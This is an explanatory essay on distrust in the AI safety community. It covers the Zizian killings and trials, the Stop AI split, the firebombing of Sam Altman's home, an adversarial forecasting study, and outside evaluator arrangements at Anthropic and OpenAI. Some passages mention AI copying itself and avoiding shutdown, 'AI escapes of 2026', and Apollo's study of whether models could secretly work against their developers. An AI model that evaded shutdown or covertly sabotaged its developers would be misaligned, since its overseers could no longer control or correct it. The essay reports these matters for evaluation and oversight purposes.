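Six people have died in events linked to the group. In 2022, members allegedly attacked Curtis Lind, a California landlord. Lind survived, but a member named Emma Borhanian died. On December 31 that year, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, at their home in Pennsylvania. Someone killed Lind in January 2025. Three days later, border agents in Vermont stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and Felix Bauckholt, whom police had been watching for several days. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group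 to work together on defense* (2026) reports the official account that Youngblut opened fire and an agent fired back. Bauckholt and agent David Maland both died.

Early coverage sometimes went beyond these facts. In *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, Read (2025) described a cult "implicated in at least six murders", but a border agent shot one of the six, Bauckholt.

### The prosecutions

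In February 2026, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had gone to trial. The cases have moved slowly since. At a September hearing in Vermont, the first in Youngblut's case for more than a year, the judge complained about how slowly the two sides were sharing evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). In Maryland, LaSota decided in November to represent herself against a federal gun charge (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

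Some details of the Maryland cases come from Ngo's article *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, which is openly hostile to the group. Ngo nevertheless acknowledges that prosecutors haven't charged LaSota with any of the killings.

| Accused | Allegation | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attacking Lind in 2022 | Trial postponed several times by February 2026 |
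| Maximilian Snyder | Killing Lind in 2025 | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Michelle Zajko | Murdering her parents in 2022 | Charged in June 2026 |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murdering Maland in 2025 | Possible death penalty; hearing set for 23 November 2026 |
| Jack LaSota | Having guns while a fugitive | Awaiting federal trial in November 2026 |
| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offences | LaSota's and Blank's cases suspended, according to Ngo |

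Youngblut and LaSota have pleaded not guilty, and Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty. In July, Youngblut's lawyer wrote that there were reasons to doubt the "accuracy and forthrightness" of law enforcement's accounts of the Vermont shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). Zajko wrote in a 2025 open letter that she didn't murder her parents, and has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself. The prosecutor thinks she was involved in their deaths but didn't act alone. She is also charged with lying to a dealer to buy the gun that killed Maland. She claims the authorities arrested her and her friends in Maryland to stop them from clearing Youngblut.

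### What the quarrel with MIRI and CFAR explains

Distrust of MIRI and CFAR explains the 2019 protest fairly well, but it explains the deaths poorly. The dead were two members of the group, a member's parents, a border agent and a landlord, Lind. None of these deaths seems to have been an attempt to settle a dispute about AI. Lind was the main witness against the people accused of an earlier attack on him, so if the prosecutors are right about his killing, the motive may have been the more ordinary one of preventing his testimony.

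Brennan argues that the violence came from the group's beliefs, mainly one about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Members held that you should always escalate when someone threatens you. The usual argument for this rule is that people won't start a fight they expect to be ruinous, so they will leave you alone if you never back down. But this works only if the other side knows about your rule, believes it and is free to walk away. A police officer who stops a car doesn't know the driver's rule, so a driver who followed it would end up in the fight it was meant to prevent.

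Brennan gives two reasons for blaming the belief rather than a controlling leader. Members had argued for it years before anyone was hurt. And Snyder, who is accused of killing Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog. Members tended to cut off their old friends, and this isolation probably made the theory seem more plausible. The group also practised a form of meditation meant to put half the brain to sleep at a time, which probably made it harder to think clearly.

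Brennan calls this analysis speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. The analysis also assumes that the accused did what prosecutors allege. If a jury accepted that Youngblut didn't start the shooting, the Vermont case would no longer support the analysis.

Fear of AI may also have contributed, though less directly. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that their beliefs about the world made them matter and justified doing strange things. Those beliefs also made everything seem equally momentous, so a gunfight with the police could feel about as serious as an argument over the dishes. The break with MIRI and CFAR could have made this worse by cutting them off from people who might have disagreed, though that is a guess.

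### The split in Stop AI

Stop AI is a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members practise civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and the group is publicly committed to non-violence.

In November 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its co-founders. The group publicly alleged that he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had made statements renouncing non-violence. The other member feared that he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. Stop AI said it had told the police and warned the companies, but knew of no specific threat. WIRED reported that on 21 November OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices.

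This account comes from the group that had just expelled the co-founder, so it doesn't prove what he did or intended. By that account, the immediate quarrel was about money, but the deeper disagreement was about what people may do to stop AI. He and the group apparently still agreed about the danger.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb over the fence of Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives.

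He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes a July hearing where the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyers weren't seeking diversion at the time. They said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and accused the district attorney of telling a false and oversimplified story. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

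It isn't certain that the attacker acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be an accomplice, but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Within two days of the petrol bomb attack, police arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and the police released them while the investigation continued.

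Moreno-Gama had written online about death, destiny and the risk of extinction from AI. Transformer reports that he also posted 34 messages over a couple of years on PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat service. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Posting on the server did not make him a member of PauseAI, and so few messages don't suggest that he worked for the group or that anyone there knew his plans.

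PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in AI safety generally condemned it too. Approval came instead from Reddit and Instagram users who joked about the attack and asked how to contribute to bail.

### Beliefs about risk, or isolation and illness

Some people think extreme beliefs about AI lead to violence. To someone who is sure that a few companies are about to kill everyone, burning down an office may look like the lesser evil. Brennan thinks such beliefs can also lead to despair. People who expect humanity to end soon may see no point in an ordinary career, but many lack the skills for a job in AI safety. Most of them end up with rejections or a series of small grants, and an unlucky few are drawn into a harmful group that promises them a part in saving the world.

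The argument for violence is weak even if AI does threaten human extinction. Burning one executive's house wouldn't stop that company, let alone its competitors, and it would discredit people trying to stop them through the law. Fear of extinction alone therefore can't explain an attack.

Others blame isolation or mental illness. Moreno-Gama's lawyers have a professional reason to emphasise psychosis, just as prosecutors have one to emphasise the list of names, but a diagnosis is stronger evidence than a lawyer's assertion. Courts have also considered the mental competence of LaSota and Dao. That is weaker evidence, because competence depends on whether a defendant can currently understand and take part in the case, and people can become ill in jail.

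Both explanations may be partly right. As with the delusions in Taylor's memoir, fear of AI may explain a disturbed person's choice of target better than his decision to attack. Without that fear, he might have chosen another target or not attacked at all.

A handful of cases is too few to show how much the beliefs matter. If attacks happen independently and one occurs in a given period, the standard 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per period. The Zizian cases don't narrow that range much, because most of the accused knew or read one another, so their cases aren't independent.

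As with the breakdowns around MIRI, a fair test would need a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 people who expect AI to cause extinction attacks someone, compared with one in 200,000 otherwise similar people who don't. The belief might then have doubled the risk, but 99,999 out of 100,000 believers would still have attacked nobody. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists aren't more dysfunctional than other people, and that their crimes get more attention because their philosophical excuses are more interesting.

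These cases show that belief in AI risk doesn't prevent violence and that a few disturbed or isolated people may use that belief to justify it, but they don't show that campaigners' warnings cause attacks.

### Effects on campaigners and researchers

People already disagreed about whether AI safety should become a mass movement, and the attack on Altman's home gave each side a new argument. Researchers at AI companies who think blunt talk of extinction is reckless can now point out that the suspect had been reading such warnings.

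Transformer draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the community raised the alarm before building a movement that could turn people's anger into political action. It notes that climate activists have talked about existential stakes for decades without the violence one might expect if such talk reliably radicalised people. The comparison is useful, but the two dangers differ because someone might imagine that attacking one laboratory could stop superintelligence, whereas no such attack could stop climate change.

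The practical effect on trust is probably worse for campaigners. Executives whose addresses were on a list have good reason to be wary of strangers outside the office, and most protesters are strangers to them. Campaigners may resent having to answer for a man they had never met. PauseAI could screen everyone who wants to post on its server, but that is hard for a group that hopes to recruit the public. Critics inside the community may suffer too, since a complaint that MIRI or CFAR is corrupt now resembles one that LaSota made.

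The size of these effects is hard to estimate because the surveys of trust within effective altruism predate both the attack and the split in Stop AI.

How a group responds can also be a reason to trust it. Condemning a petrol bomb is easy for a campaign, so PauseAI's statement, though clear, would have been much the same whether or not its leaders were sincere. Stop AI did something harder when it publicly accused its own co-founder, which was bound to make the group look dangerous, and warned the companies whose doors it had been blocking.

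## Attempts to restore trust

Some remedies for distrust give people better reasons to trust, either by changing how others behave or by making it possible to check their behavior. Other remedies only make people feel more trusting. For example, a friendly picnic might improve a protester's opinion of AI researchers without making any researcher more careful. Ngo and Critch wanted powerful groups to become less threatening. Therapy and peer support may help people cope with distress. Other attempts have addressed factual disagreements, doubts about how AI companies behave, and the mistreatment of individuals.

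### Structured debate about the facts

People often suspect that their opponents haven't listened to the arguments. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what happens when they do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The worried group consisted of safety researchers and well-informed generalists. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of that group.

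The project lasted eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. Moderators stepped in a few times when the discussion turned combative.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
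|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

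The two groups' estimates hardly converged, and some of the changes had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk up to 2100. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some warning sign. If the sign would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4%, its absence must lower the estimate to about 0.4%, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, have to average 1%. So even a good crux will probably change people's estimates only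 a little. Participants and staff thought of about 250 candidates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The sceptics and the worried group learned a good deal about why they disagreed. The sceptics also expected powerful AI, and many thought that even a 1% risk was far too high, but they assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived. Sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, though they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more worried. The AI escapes of 2026 are roughly what they had in mind.

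Readers drew different conclusions from the stalemate. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one person suggested that people who predict a break with the past need more complicated arguments than people who can point out that it has never happened. Another agreed that this was probably why the worried group relied on complicated arguments, but replied that an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. The second commenter also suspected the worried group of bias, because being right would make its members some of the most important people in history.

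Academics who have worked with their opponents report somewhat more changes of mind. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. People may overstate their own open-mindedness, so the 34% figure may be too high.

Debate of this kind can show people that an opponent is sincere and well informed, though it can't make anyone more honest. It would have helped Ben, the imaginary critic who became suspicious partly because he underestimated how many sincere people would join an AI company. But the institute didn't measure trust before and after. It also chose people who disagreed about the size of the danger, whereas much of the distrust in AI safety is between people who agree that the danger is large. A similar project with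 Anthropic employees and the campaigners who want them to resign would be a better test.

For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, because people expect friends whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. But this means that two groups who distrust each other will learn less from each other's changes of mind, and so may keep disagreeing about the facts.

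### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

People who doubt a company's conduct need to see what it does, which a debate with its staff won't show them. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". But early in the negotiations, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic answered that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

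On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

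Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in that tier.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had, and that METR was too small for the job and too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an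 accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models, which it also uses for other research. The lack of payment removes one obvious motive for leniency, but METR's staff still have friends at those companies.

An earlier project, separate from the new arrangement, provides some evidence of how METR behaves. Between mid-August and late October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that the company's public risk report had understated the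 acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

Those findings were awkward for a company about to sell shares, so METR's friendships didn't stop it from contradicting Anthropic. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that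 the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

This is the old argument about information hazards, and it may be correct. Readers who trust METR have learned something about Anthropic they couldn't have learned from the company, but those who trust neither have gained much less, because they have to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's four assessors

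On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, whose jobs differ considerably. OpenAI keeps the right to redact confidential information and to ask assessors to delay publication, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Finding out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
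| METR | Looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | Judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Studying the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

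Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

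In September Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics think OpenAI hasn't delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

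Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what outsiders examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn also think the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible partners, but complains that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

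That last complaint is the most important one for trust. An assessor who studies one training run may make the model safer, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's hope that assessors will find failures it hadn't anticipated. But studying a training run doesn't show someone who distrusts OpenAI whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to addressing that concern, because METR can publish findings about the company's practices. The first real test of either arrangement will come when an assessor finds something the company badly wants to keep quiet. Both were only weeks old at the start of December, so it's too early to say whether either has changed how a company behaves.

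### Complaints about individuals

Misconduct between individuals needs a different remedy, because the evidence is often private and the people involved may depend on one another for work. The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team takes confidential reports of harassment and other bad behaviour, advises local organisers and can bar people from the movement's main conferences.

Confidentiality makes it easier for people to come forward, but it also lets outsiders see little of how the team makes decisions. One case became public in February 2023, when a board member of the charity that then housed CEA resigned and apologised over a sexual harassment complaint involving him. The team's community liaison had known about the complaint since 2021 and acknowledged mistakes in handling it. Critics concluded that a team inside CEA couldn't be relied on to deal with powerful people.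 However, a single known failure can't show how the team handles ordinary cases, because its successes mostly stay secret.

In September 2023 Ben Pace of Lightcone published a long report on his investigation of Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects. Two former employees, who had lived and travelled with its founders, alleged that Nonlinear had paid them very little in cash, made them dependent on the founders and pressed them to take legal risks such as driving without a licence. They also said they feared retaliation. Pace gave them pseudonyms and paid each of them $5,000 for coming forward. He told readers that he had searched for negative information and hadn't tried to give a balanced picture.

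Nonlinear denied the main charges. Its founders had asked Pace to wait a week while they gathered evidence, and threatened to sue for libel if he didn't, but he published anyway. They published their full reply in December, with many screenshots. They said that the job had included housing, food and travel as well as cash, and that the employees had known this when they accepted it. In response to the claim that they had left one employee without vegan food while she was ill, they cited messages that they said showed them offering her some.

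The argument then moved to whether Pace had been fair. The blogger TracingWoodgrains argued that a responsible newspaper would have waited for the evidence, and that readers had condemned Nonlinear after hearing one side. Habryka, who had worked with Pace on the investigation, defended the decision, arguing that delay would have given Nonlinear time to pressure the sources. Both risks were real, but a week is short compared with the months Pace had already spent, and he could have corrected the details about the food before thousands of people read them.

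The report gave future employees information they could act on, and it may have made other small organisations more careful about living with their staff. It also took hundreds of hours, and neither side's documents settled the dispute. An independent investigator who heard from both sides before publishing would be fairer, provided somebody other than the accused or their friends paid for the work. Such investigations would make trust more deserved by catching real misconduct and clearing the wrongly accused.

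### The case for some distrust

Some people think the community's mistake was to trust too much. Sam Bankman-Fried shared its language and goals and gave it a lot of money, and few people questioned where the money came from. On this view, anything that only makes members feel better about one another could make the next fraud easier.

A slightly more suspicious charity might still have missed the fraud at FTX, since professional investors also put money into the company, although they had more to lose and better access to its accounts. But even without detecting a fraud, a charity can prepare for one by asking what would happen to its grantees if the money disappeared.

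How much suspicion is useful depends on what people do with it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 organisations are dishonest, and that an alert observer suspects 16 of those 20 but also 98 of the 980 honest ones. Only 14% of the 114 suspects are then dishonest. That is a good reason to ask all 114 for their accounts, but not to denounce them, because answering the request would take an honest organisation perhaps a day, whereas its staff could lose their jobs over a false public accusation.
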